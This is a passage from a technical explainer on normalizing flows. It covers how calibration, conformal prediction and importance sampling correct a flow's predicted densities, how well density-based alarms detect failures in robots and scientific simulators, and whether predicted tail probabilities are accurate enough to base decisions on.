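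Applying the same correction to every input also doesn't help when the errors differ between inputs. In the earlier example with 99% coverage in dry weather and 81% in rain, the average is already 90%, so there seems to be nothing to correct. One remedy is to fit a separate correction for each condition. *Artifact-Conditioned Interval Diagnostics for Flow-Matching Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) compares one scale factor per parameter with a separate factor for each type of artifact in simulated gravitational-wave data. In practice, a classifier has to guess which artifact is present. Both approaches change only the widths of the intervals for individual parameters, so they can't fix a wrong center or correlation.

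### Latent recalibration

When the outcome is a single number, a common correction is quantile recalibration, which relabels the model's quantiles. If 15% of held-out outcomes fall below the model's 5% quantile, that value becomes the 15% quantile. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) adapts the method to calibrate forecasts for particular outcomes.

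Dheur and Ben Taieb extended the idea to outcomes with several numbers by applying it to the lengths of latent codes. Their method, latent recalibration, works as follows for a flow with a standard Gaussian base distribution in d dimensions:

1. Compute the length of the latent code, ‖f(x; c)‖, for every pair in a calibration set.
2. Fit a smooth cumulative distribution F_L to these lengths.
3. Define a stretch r(l) = F_L⁻¹(F_χ(l)), where F_χ is the chi distribution that the lengths should follow. The stretch sends the median chi length to the median observed length, and does the same for every other quantile.
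4. To draw a sample, draw Gaussian noise z, change its length from l to r(l) without changing its direction, and pass it through the flow as usual.

The stretch is invertible, so the corrected model is still a flow with an explicit density. Around a point at distance l from the center, it stretches the outward direction by r′(l) and the other d − 1 directions by r(l)/l. The change-of-variables formula therefore gives

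p_new(x|c) = p_Z(z) × |det J(x; c)| / [ (r(l)/l)^(d−1) × r′(l) ]

where z is the noise that the stretch sends to the latent code of x, and l is the length of z. This simplifies to

p_new(x|c) = p(x|c) × h_L(k) / h_χ(k)

where k is the length of the outcome's latent code, h_L is the density of the observed lengths and h_χ is the chi density. If codes of a certain length are twice as common as they should be, the corrected density there is twice as high.

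Suppose x has two components and the calibration codes are typically 1.5 times too long, so r(l) = 1.5l. In the worked example of a coupling layer, the outcome (3, 5) had the latent code (1, 2) and a density of 0.0065. The correction raises this density to 0.0116 and lowers the density at the center of the prediction from 0.080 to 0.035. The outcome was just outside the original 90% region but is well inside the new one.

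Latent recalibration consistently reduced the latent calibration error on the 29 tabular datasets and improved the negative log-likelihood on most of them. It also improved the coverage of highest-density regions on most datasets, although it isn't designed to. On the animal images, it reduced the latent calibration error from 0.474 to 0.009.

With n calibration cases, the method formally guarantees that the probability that a new code is inside a corrected ball differs from the stated probability by at most (1 + λ)/(n + 1), where λ is the largest number of ranks by which the smooth curve misses the observed lengths. With 1,000 cases and a λ of 4, the difference is at most half a percentage point.

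But the guarantee holds only if the calibration set is separate from the data used to fit the flow. Dheur and Ben Taieb had no spare images, so they calibrated the image flow on its training data, and the guarantee doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to their tabular data either, because they reused the validation sets for calibration. Calibrating on training data can fail if the flow is overfitted, but the low error on the test images suggests that this flow had not memorized much.

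The correction is the same for every input and in every direction, so it can't shift a prediction. If a one-dimensional flow has the right spread but always predicts one standard deviation too far to the left, latent recalibration widens the spread by 41% and leaves the center in place. If the flow gives left and right turns a 50% chance each but every car turns left, the lengths of the latent vectors are already correct, so recalibration changes nothing. The final version of the paper, by Dheur and Ben Taieb, also covers models trained by flow matching.

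### Conformal prediction with a flow

Conformal prediction gives up the corrected density and returns only a region, but its coverage guarantee does not depend on a smooth fit. Fang, Tan and Huang (2025), in *CONTRA*, apply it to the lengths of latent codes:

1. Train the flow on one part of the data and keep n other pairs as a calibration set.
2. Compute the length of the latent code for each calibration pair.
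3. For a coverage of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest length as the radius, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input c, predict that x is in the region whose latent codes are no longer than this radius.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cars, each outcome has two numbers, and the target is 90%. Then k = 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If the 18th smallest latent code length is 2.9, the region contains every outcome whose latent code is no longer than 2.9. The flow gives this region a probability of 98.5%, so it was overconfident. The correction increases the radius of its 90% region from 2.15 to 2.9.

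The proof uses only the ranking of the lengths. If the 19 calibration cars and the new car are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new car's length is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The new car is inside the region unless its length is one of the two largest, so the probability that it is inside is 18/20, or 90%. This holds however bad the flow is, although a bad flow gives larger regions. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two lengths are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

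With 19 cars, a 99% region would need the 20th smallest of 19 lengths, which does not exist, so the region has to include every possible outcome. A useful 99.9% region needs at least 999 calibration cases, and they should come from separate drives to be exchangeable with a new case.

Fang and colleagues tested 90% regions on six real datasets. The table compares the volume of the flow's regions with that of the best box-shaped regions they tried.

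| What the model predicts | Numbers in x | Calibration cases | Coverage of the flow's regions | Volume of the box, as a multiple of the flow's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a protein residue | 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.95 |
| Where a New York taxi drops its passenger | 2 | 1,200 | 89% | 1.2 |
| Heating and cooling loads of a building | 2 | 154 | 87% | 1.4 |
| Prices in a supply-chain competition | 2 | 1,000 | 89% | 1.1 |
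| River flow at two sites | 2 | 1,801 | 91% | 2.3 |
| River flow at four sites | 4 | 1,801 | 90% | 19 |

The flow's advantage was largest with four outputs, where a box includes many unlikely combinations of values. A competing method that puts small balls around the flow's samples gave smaller regions on the protein and building datasets, but larger regions on the other four datasets.

Fang and colleagues attribute the 87% coverage on the building data to the small dataset. The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and with a single set of 154 cases, the true coverage typically differs from the target by about 2.4 percentage points. But they averaged over 20 splits, which should cancel most of this variation. The rest of the shortfall may come from the test cases, if all the splits shared the same ones, as in the paper's synthetic experiments.

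The regions of Dheur and Ben Taieb are the same as these if latent recalibration uses the raw ranks of the lengths instead of a smooth curve. But the raw ranks produce a step function, which has no useful density.

A flow maps a ball to a connected region, so this method can't return separate pieces. Fang and colleagues consider this an advantage because connected regions are easier to interpret, but the method works badly at the junction. Even with a perfect flow, the 90% region would run from about 23 meters left to 22 meters right, although two strips with a combined width of 13 meters would be enough.

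Thresholding the density instead would allow two strips. But a spread-out prediction has low density everywhere, so a single threshold for all inputs gives too little coverage where outcomes vary most. Laplante describes HPD-split, a method that avoids this by using the probability the model gives to points of higher density, which is comparable between inputs.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

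The ranking argument pools all the calibration cases, so it guarantees coverage only on average. Coverage could be 99% in dry weather and 81% in rain. If the weather is recorded, calibrating separately for dry and rainy cases gives at least 90% in both, but this grouping is impossible when nearly every input is unique.

A guarantee for every input would have to hold for every possible distribution. Suppose one case in a million falls in a tiny neighborhood around an input c, and a second distribution differs from the real one only there, where it places all the outcomes at some distant point. With 1,000 recorded cases, there is a 99.9% chance that none comes from the neighborhood. The method then receives the same data under both distributions and returns the same region for c. For the guarantee to hold under the second distribution, the region must include the distant point almost 90% of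 the time. Since this point could be anywhere, the region must usually include almost any given point, which makes it useless.

Laplante credits Vovk, Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues with the formal versions of this result. Guaranteeing useful coverage for every input therefore requires an assumption about the data, such as that p(x|c) changes gradually with c.

### Pivotal scores and branched flows

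Conformal prediction ranks cases by a score, and Fang and colleagues use the length of the latent code. Laplante proves that, if cases are independent draws from the same distribution, conformal regions have the same coverage at every input exactly when the score is pivotal, meaning that it has the same distribution at every input. If the flow is correct, the latent length is pivotal because it follows the chi distribution for every input c. Coverage varies when the flow is more overconfident for some inputs than for others.

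Laplante's correction makes any score approximately pivotal. A second model, which can be a conditional flow, learns the distribution of the score for each c. The correction replaces the score with its rank within that distribution, and conformal prediction uses the ranks. If latent codes tend to be longer in rain, the second model can learn this, and the prediction regions grow in rain and shrink in dry weather, but their shape for a given input stays the same. The second model only has to learn the distribution of one number, however many dimensions x has.

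Average coverage remains guaranteed even if the second model is wrong, but coverage at each input depends on how accurate that model is. Laplante proves that the mean squared coverage error over inputs is at most twice the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned score distributions. For example, a divergence of 0.005 limits the root-mean-square error to 10 percentage points. Users usually cannot calculate this bound because the divergence is normally unknown.

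Learning the score's distribution can also require a lot of data. Laplante derives an error bound that shrinks with more training data, at a rate that depends on the smoothness of the distributions and the number of input features. With 10 features and very smooth score distributions that may change about as fast as the inputs do, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data. Real problems may need less, but assuming that the distributions change gradually can still leave a lot to learn.

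These methods assume that the calibration data come from the same distribution as new cases. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow*, try to relax this assumption for outcomes that are a single number. They use data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and assume that new cases come from an unknown mixture of those sources. Their flow has one branch for inputs and another for outcomes, and it learns to make pairs from each source resemble the calibration pairs. For a new case, the method works in three steps:

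1. The input branch converts c into an input that resembles the calibration data.
2. A conformal method that predicts quantiles builds a region for the converted input.
3. The outcome branch, run backwards, converts this region into one for the original case.

The input branch cannot use x, because x is unknown when the model makes a prediction. The guarantee therefore holds only if the conversion succeeds for inputs and outcomes together and the region in step 2 has the right coverage at every input. The conformal method only approximates that coverage.

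Xu and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, including bicycle rentals, road traffic, hospital records and influenza cases. They measured the largest coverage error in any group of similar inputs containing at least 10% of the test cases. Their method had a lower error than five alternatives, but some error remained even when there was no shift, because step 2 uses an inexact method.

The theory behind the method bounds the average coverage error by the Wasserstein distance between calibration and test data. But the general version of the bound includes a constant that remains even when the distance is zero, so it supports the method's design more than any particular coverage figure. Shifts of a kind missing from the sources also remain a problem. If none of the sources includes journeys with the road on the right closed, nothing in the data would stop the method from predicting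 right turns when that road is closed.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can correct a single prediction without a calibration set, but it needs a formula for the likelihood p(c|x). No such formula exists for a driver's behavior. In gravitational-wave astronomy, x describes a source, such as two colliding black holes, and c is the signal recorded by the detectors. *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* (2025) models c as a wave that can be computed from x plus Gaussian noise, which gives a formula for the likelihood.

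DINGO, a software package for this kind of inference, first trains a conditional flow on simulated signals by neural posterior estimation. For each new observation, it draws N samples x_i from the flow and gives each one a weight:

w_i = p(c|x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i|c)

Here p(x_i) is the prior density and q is the flow's density. The numerator is proportional to the true posterior, so a sample gets a large weight where the flow's density is too low and a small weight where it is too high. Weighted averages of the samples then estimate properties of the true posterior, including its center and correlations. Temperature scaling and latent recalibration can't correct the flow's errors in either of these.

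The weights also allow small changes to the problem without retraining the flow. *Identification and characterization of distorted gravitational waves by lensing using deep learning* (2025) uses them to adapt the flow when the noise model for an observation differs slightly from the one used in the simulations. In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), the flow infers 20 parameters and a separate step draws a 21st, the orbital phase. The weights then correct all 21 together.

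### Effective sample size

If a few samples have most of the weight, the result is less precise than the number of samples suggests. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

With 10 equal weights, the effective sample size n_eff is 10. If nine samples have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 9, n_eff is 18²/90 = 3.6. Dividing n_eff by the number of samples N gives the efficiency, which would be 100% for a perfect flow.

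Unlike a coverage test, the efficiency measures the quality of the prediction for a single input. According to *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Dax and colleagues found that low efficiency can reveal problems such as observations unlike the training data.

The number of parameters affects what counts as a good efficiency. The table shows the long-run efficiency for a Gaussian posterior with independent coordinates, when the flow has the right center but the wrong spread in every coordinate.

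| Flow's spread | Efficiency, 1 coordinate | Efficiency, 20 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too wide | 95% | 38% |
| Twice as wide | 66% | 0.03% |
| 20% too narrow | 83% | 2% |
| Half as wide | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |

A flow whose individual intervals are nearly right can still have an efficiency of only a few percent, because small errors multiply across coordinates. Predictions that are too narrow are more harmful than ones that are too wide because they leave too few samples in the tails.

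*BilbyFlow* (2026), which describes another package for gravitational waves, classes an efficiency of about 1% or more as good. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) uses a standard of 5,000 effective samples, which would take 500,000 draws at 1% efficiency. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) requires about 500 effective samples, so that a few heavily weighted samples cannot determine which of two models fits the data better.

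Reweighting a flow's samples may correct even a poor prediction. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) tested this on the simulated observation for which its flow's mass estimates were worst. The error, measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the flow's estimates and those of a slower, standard analysis, fell from 0.355 to 0.0105 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. The efficiency was only 0.2%, so a million samples gave an effective sample size of about 2,000. Drawing the samples took less than 80 seconds, but reweighting them took about 12 hours of processor time. This was still faster than the standard analysis, but it removed most of the flow's speed advantage.

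### Regions without samples

The efficiency can be high even when the samples miss part of the posterior, because weights are computed only at points sampled from the flow. Suppose the true posterior has two peaks with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The flow has the right shape for both, but gives the smaller peak a probability of only 1 in 100,000. Among 10,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that none lands in the smaller peak. If none does, all the weights are equal and the efficiency is 100%, but the corrected posterior still omits the peak that holds 30% of the true probability.

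If one sample lands there, its weight is about 43,000 times that of each of the others, and the effective sample size drops from 10,000 to about 1.5. A single draw can therefore change the score from perfect to disastrous for the same flow and observation. The average weight estimates p(c), the overall probability of the observation. If no sample lands on the missing peak, this estimate is 30% too low, which could in principle reveal the problem, but the correct value is usually unknown.

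The opposite error, where the flow puts probability where the true posterior has almost none, is less serious because those samples get weights near zero and are only wasted. Training on the negative log-likelihood favors this safer error, but the flow can still miss a peak that appears only for rare observations.

*Normalizing Flow Regression for Bayesian Inference with Offline Likelihood Evaluations* (Li, Huggins and colleagues, 2025) recommends an additional check, which fits a Pareto distribution to the largest weights and estimates its shape parameter, k̂. This parameter rises as extreme weights become more common, and a value above 0.7 suggests that the flow is a poor match. On one six-dimensional problem, the median k̂ was 0.64 with 100 samples but 0.88 with 1,000, even though other measures showed a good match to the target. Li and colleagues suspect that the flow underestimated a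 long tail. This check also uses only the samples drawn, so it would miss a peak that none of them had reached.

A more independent test is to compare the flow's posterior with one estimated without the flow. *Comparing next-generation detector configurations for high-redshift gravitational wave sources* does this with a standard package called Bilby. The test takes much longer, so it can cover only some of the observations.

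The weights also cannot reveal an error in the likelihood itself. In the earlier example of the simulator with a fixed offset, the flow and the formula can match exactly, so the efficiency is 100% even though the inferred parameter is wrong.

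## Does a low density reliably signal that something has gone wrong?

Engineers can use a flow as an alarm by fitting it to data from normal operation and stopping the system whenever the density of an observation falls below a threshold. This requires no examples of failure, which are hard to collect and too varied to list. But a low density only shows that an observation is unusual, and unusual situations are often harmless. In tests on robots, such alarms stopped many runs that would have succeeded and missed most failures in familiar conditions.

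A conditional flow's own density, p(x|c), can't show whether the input c is familiar, because it integrates to 1 for every c. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a second flow, fitted to p(c), the distribution of inputs in normal operation. Once x has occurred, a low p(x|c) can flag an outcome that is common in general but unlikely in the situation, such as a right turn by a car signaling left.

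### Density depends on the coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021), Le Lan and Dinh argued that even the exact density is an unreliable way to detect anomalies, because it depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the speeds on a road are spread evenly between 10 and 30 meters per second, so the density is 0.05 at every speed in that range. If we instead record the time each car takes to cover 100 meters, the change-of-variables formula gives a car with speed v a density of 0.05 × v²/100 per second, which is 0.45 for the fastest cars and 0.05 for the slowest. A threshold of 0.1 would then flag the slowest fifth of the cars, although all speeds are equally common. Changing from meters to centimeters does less harm, because it multiplies every density by the same factor and the threshold can be rescaled to match.

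When there are many coordinates, typical observations also don't lie where the density is highest. Take 100 independent sensors whose readings follow a standard Gaussian. The density is highest when every sensor reads exactly 0, but the squared length of a typical set of readings is about 100, so the density at the center is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times the typical density. If all the sensors froze at their average reading, a low-density alarm would not go off. A second threshold for densities that are too high would catch this fault. Neither threshold would catch 99 sensors frozen at 0 and one reading of 10, because the squared length is again 100 and the density is therefore typical.

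### Flows that preferred unfamiliar images

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. They explained that the house numbers had similar average pixel values but varied less, which put them closer to the region of highest density.

A Gaussian model shows how large this effect can be. Say each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color image has the same mean in the training images and the unfamiliar ones, but a standard deviation of 1 in the training images and 0.5 in the unfamiliar ones. The log-density of the unfamiliar images is then higher than that of the training images by an average of 0.375 × 3,072 = 1,152.

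*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) offers a second explanation. Flows mostly learn how neighboring pixels are related, and these relations are similar in most natural images. A coupling layer can predict one pixel from its neighbors without information about what the picture shows. Flows detected unfamiliar images better when the researchers fitted them to features from a network trained to recognize objects.

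Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) later argued in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that errors in the learned density are a more plausible cause of the failure than the geometry of high dimensions. They also proved that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance without some assumption about what the unfamiliar data look like.

### Alarms for robots

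Many robots learn tasks by imitating successful demonstrations. The control program, called a policy, is often a conditional flow in which c is what the robot observes and x is its next few movements. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, fitted a second flow to the observations alone. Each observation combined image features with the robot's own state and contained between 274 and 6,732 numbers.

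They tried two scores, the density and the squared length of the latent code. The density requires an integral of the trace that is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, while they estimated the latent code's squared length with a single step of the flow. This second score leaves out the determinant, so the two can disagree. At the junction, a car stopped in the middle of the road has 70% of the probability to its left, which gives it an unremarkable latent code of about 0.5. Its density is nearly zero only because the flow stretches the noise so much there. An alarm based on the latent code's length would miss this car. It would also miss the frozen sensors, because it only detects codes that are too long.

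The latent-code score did fairly well in practice. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, with and without a bump to the camera, using two measures of accuracy. The latent-code score ranked in the top three in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It often jumped at the moment of failure, for example when an object slipped from the gripper. It took about 0.04 seconds per time step to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that draws 256 action samples.

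Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The best score in each case had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages overstate how well any single score would do, because nobody knows in advance which one will be best.

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead used a conditional flow, where x is the movement of points on the relevant objects over 12 time steps and c is the robot's state and assigned task. The task also sets the center of the base distribution, so each task has its own region of latent codes. The score is the negative log-likelihood.

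They trained the flow on 50 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks, then staged three kinds of fault. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random moment after the fault scores higher than a random moment before it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Fault | RC-NF | 2025 latent-code alarm | GPT-5 watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays open | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
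| Object slips from the gripper | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Object goes to the wrong compartment | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Both the robot's state and the task input mattered. Without the robot's state, the AUC for the open gripper fell to 0.63, because an object that nobody touches looks normal on its own. In another test, the researchers added the wrong compartments to the training data as separate tasks, so those movements were familiar but still wrong for the current task. RC-NF's performance hardly changed, but a version without the task input fell to about 0.6 and the 2025 alarm fell to chance.

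The comparison is limited because the simulator supplied each object's initial location and the researchers designed the three faults themselves. The AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many failures the alarm would catch at the threshold an operator chose.

### What the threshold guarantees

Suppose an engineer sets the alarm threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. A new successful run of the same kind then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of setting off the alarm, by the conformal argument from the previous section. Xu and colleagues used a version of this method with a threshold that changes during the run and a target of 5% false alarms.

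The guarantee covers only successful runs. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of runs would satisfy it while catching only 5% of failures. Estimating the share of failures an alarm misses requires testing it on actual failures. If it catches all of 29 independent failures, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of failures of that kind, but it could still miss other kinds.

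Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high for a reliable robot. If the robot fails in 1% of runs, 10,000 runs contain 100 failures and 9,900 successes. An alarm with that false-alarm rate would stop about 495 successful runs even if it caught every failure, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

The guarantee also requires new successful runs to resemble the old ones. When Xu and colleagues gave real robots a crumpled towel or one of a new color, most methods sometimes flagged nearly every run if their thresholds came from familiar runs. Some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that these should perhaps count as failures. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but nobody can do this for a change they haven't foreseen.

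The nominal false-alarm level can be misleading even without such a change. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) found that thresholds with a nominal level of 5% flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal moments, and those with a nominal level of 99% flagged only 10% to 15%. Some gap is expected, because the level refers to whole runs with at least one alarm, while these percentages count single moments. An operator therefore has to measure the alarm rate as well as choose a level.

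### False alarms and missed failures

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measured both kinds of error. They fitted the latent-code alarm to the policy's internal features. To set each threshold, they took the highest score from each of 10 or 20 successful runs and used the 90th percentile of those scores, so about 10% of similar successful runs should set off the alarm.

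They compared it with an alarm based on disagreement between two policies trained separately on the same data. For each input c, it measures how much their velocities differ along the path from noise to action. With exact velocity fields v₁ and v₂, and under some smoothness conditions,

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫ t/(1 − t) × E‖v₁(x_t, t, c) − v₂(x_t, t, c)‖² dt

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the average is over the first policy's paths. The velocities therefore give an estimate of how far apart the two predicted densities are, without anyone having to compute either density.

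| Test | Failures caught, latent code | Successes stopped, latent code | Failures caught, disagreement | Successes stopped, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated block pushing, familiar conditions | About 19% | 13% | 38% | 11% |
| Simulated household tasks, changed conditions | 99% | 63% | 92% | 34% |
| Real robot, new objects in the background | 90% | 51% | 60% | 13% |

In the first test, the policy had learned from only 50 demonstrations and failed in 80% of its runs, although nothing about the setting was new. The latent-code alarm flagged few of these failures, and only slightly more often than it flagged successful runs.

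In the second test, changes to the camera, lighting, background and other conditions made almost everything look unfamiliar. The policy still succeeded in 60% of runs under changed lighting, but the latent-code alarm stopped 73% of those successful runs. An alarm that always went off would have a 100% detection rate, so the latent-code alarm's 99% is less impressive than it seems.

Disagreement was the better signal on average, with a balanced accuracy of 72% compared with 64%, but it still missed 40% of failures on the real robot. In one task, placing a toy brick in a drawer, it caught only 30% of failures, while the latent-code alarm caught 72%. Like any ensemble, it also misses errors that both policies share. Running the second policy added 89 milliseconds to the 170 the robot needed to choose its next movements.

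### Predicting motion instead

Another way to avoid the density is to predict what should happen next and flag an anomaly when the prediction is wrong. Rolland and colleagues tested this on two tasks, sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt and setting a table. Both models used the objects' positions and their relations to one another. One predicted the objects' future positions and used its error as the anomaly score. The other used a flow's negative log-likelihood of features that a network extracted from the same data.

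The table gives averages over five training runs. The Matthews correlation combines both kinds of error into one number, which is 1 for a perfect alarm and 0 for guessing.

| Measure | Waste, prediction | Waste, density | Table, prediction | Table, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal moments flagged | 82% | 70% | 84% | 87% |
| Normal moments flagged | 20% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
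| Its standard deviation between training runs | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Prediction was clearly better than the flow on the conveyor belt task and about equal on the table task. Its Matthews correlation also varied less between training runs, although the share of abnormal moments it flagged on the table task varied more. One possible reason for the flow's instability is that, according to the researchers' description, the whole model was trained to maximize the likelihood of its own features. A feature network trained this way can raise the density by squeezing its features together, without learning anything about the task.

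A method that scores without a neural network did better than either learned approach in the main experiments. It compares each object's path, and the correlations between paths, with those in the demonstrations. With calibrated thresholds, it averaged a Matthews correlation of 0.64 on the two tasks, compared with 0.57 for the prediction model and 0.33 for the 2025 latent-code alarm. A flow's density did nearly as well as prediction on the table task when both used object positions, so the choice of features may matter more than the choice of score. The results for RC-NF and for the image flows also suggest this.

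### Testing a scientific simulator

The same idea can test whether a simulator fits real data. The evidence is the probability that the simulator gives to the observed data c, averaged over the prior for its hidden parameters x:

p(c) = ∫ p(c|x) p(x) dx

Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, estimate it by training an unconditional flow on simulated datasets. They reject the simulator at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of new simulated datasets have a lower density than the real one. As with the successful robot runs, this level limits how often the test rejects a correct simulator but doesn't show how often it detects a wrong one.

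They tried the test on a simulated epidemic in a population of 100, observed at ten points in time. In the true model, people catch the disease, recover and become immune. For each of five candidate models, they trained a flow on 2,000 simulations, then tested all five on 1,000 datasets from the true model.

At the 5% level, the test rejected the true model in 3.6% of cases. Its rejection rate was 42% both for a model in which nobody recovers and for one in which the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infected. Doubling the level to 10% raised the rates for these two wrong models by less than one percentage point, so most of the remaining datasets must have looked quite ordinary under them. The test hardly ever rejected a fourth model, in which immunity can fade, because that model behaves almost like the true one if immunity fades slowly.

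Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is correct. The simulator with a fixed offset would also pass, because the offset leaves the readings looking normal. The test also depends on the coordinates of the data, because a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter which datasets have the lowest density.

Comparing two simulators avoids the problem with coordinates, because the ratio of their evidence, called the Bayes factor, stays the same under any smooth invertible change of coordinates. Such a change multiplies both densities by the same amount. Chatha and colleagues use a traditional scale on which a ratio above 100 is decisive.

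The Bayes factor favors the model that made the narrower correct prediction. If one model spreads its density evenly from 0% to 100% of people infected, and another spreads it evenly from 40% to 60%, an outcome of 50% favors the second by a factor of 5. The width of each prediction depends partly on the prior, so the Bayes factor can favor a worse simulator over a good one that has a vague prior. It will also favor one of the candidates even if all of them are wrong.

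## Is the predicted density accurate enough to choose actions by?

A predicted density can guide a choice in advance, such as whether a car should brake, as well as trigger an alarm after something has happened. For rare and serious harms, choosing actions this way works only if very small probabilities are accurate, and existing tests of flows haven't shown that they are. Researchers have applied flows to driving, rare failures and power grids, but only the power-grid study tested decisions. Its best schedules failed in 9% of cases.

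### From a density to a decision

Suppose braking costs C and a collision would cost L. If the car keeps going, its expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of a collision. Braking is better on average when pL exceeds C, which gives the rule

brake if p > C/L

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as braking, the threshold is 0.001. If braking only reduces the damage, L is the part of the loss that braking avoids. With a flow, p is the integral of p(x|c) over all outcomes x that lead to a collision.

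Estimating small probabilities by sampling takes many samples. If the flow's density implies a collision risk of 0.002, twice the threshold, there is still a 14% chance that 1,000 samples will include no collisions. Estimating a risk of 0.001 to within about 10% takes around 100,000 samples. When x is just a position on the road, summing the density over a fine grid takes less computation.

*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) credits earlier research with showing that, if forecasts are calibrated, acting as if they were true gives the best average result. But it is the best only for someone who knows nothing except the forecast. Suppose the risk is 0.0001 in dry weather and 0.0017 in rain, both are equally common, and a flow that ignores the weather always predicts 0.0009. The forecast is calibrated, but the car never brakes, and in rain its expected loss from not braking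 is 1.7 times the loss from braking.

### Correct coverage with the wrong tail

Suppose a flow predicts that the sideways position of a car in the next lane will be Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters. The cars would collide if that car drifted 66 centimeters toward ours. That is 3.3 predicted standard deviations, so the predicted risk is 0.0005, half the threshold, and our car keeps going.

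If the true standard deviation is 25 centimeters, the margin is only 2.64 standard deviations and the risk is 0.0041, four times the threshold. The table compares this case with one in which the true distribution has heavier tails, a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled so that the 95% interval is exactly right.

| True distribution | Outcomes inside predicted 90% interval | Outcomes inside predicted 95% interval | True risk |
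|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 90% | 95% | 0.0005 |
| Gaussian, 25% wider | 81% | 88% | 0.0041 |
| Heavier tails | 92% | 95% | 0.0047 |

In the last case, the flow would pass a coverage test at 95% and look slightly underconfident at 90%, but the true risk is about ten times the predicted risk. Good coverage at 90% or 95% therefore doesn't show that the tail is accurate. Flows are prone to this error because a Gaussian base and a transformation that can stretch it only by a limited amount produce light tails. Testing the tail directly takes thousands of independent cases.

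Even mild overconfidence can matter. The 95% intervals of the radar flow described earlier covered 90% of coordinates in the hardest new environment. If both the predictions and the errors were Gaussian, this would mean the true spread was 19% larger than predicted. A margin with a predicted risk of 0.0005 would then have a true risk of 0.0028.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a separate kind of calibration for extreme outcomes, which applies when x is a single number. It has two requirements for outcomes above a high level t:

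- The fraction of outcomes above t should match the average predicted probability of exceeding t.
- When an outcome does exceed t, the amount by which it does so should follow the predicted distribution of such excesses.

Both conditions must hold increasingly well as t rises toward the largest possible outcome. In one of their examples, the forecasts give the right average probability of exceeding every level, but the predicted spread on a given day is unrelated to the true spread. The worst outcomes tend to occur on days when the true spread is unusually large, and the forecasts fail to identify those days. Extreme outcomes are therefore almost always worse than predicted, and someone who relied on these forecasts would prepare far too little.

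Choosing the flow with the best held-out likelihood doesn't guarantee an accurate tail. Log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, so the true distribution gets the best average score. But Allen and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no such rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, because the difference in average score can be arbitrarily small. Giving extreme outcomes more weight during training doesn't guarantee an accurate tail either, according to *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025). The paper suggests adding a measure of tail error to the loss, but the training data would still need to contain enough extreme outcomes to measure that error.

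### What the studies of flows measured

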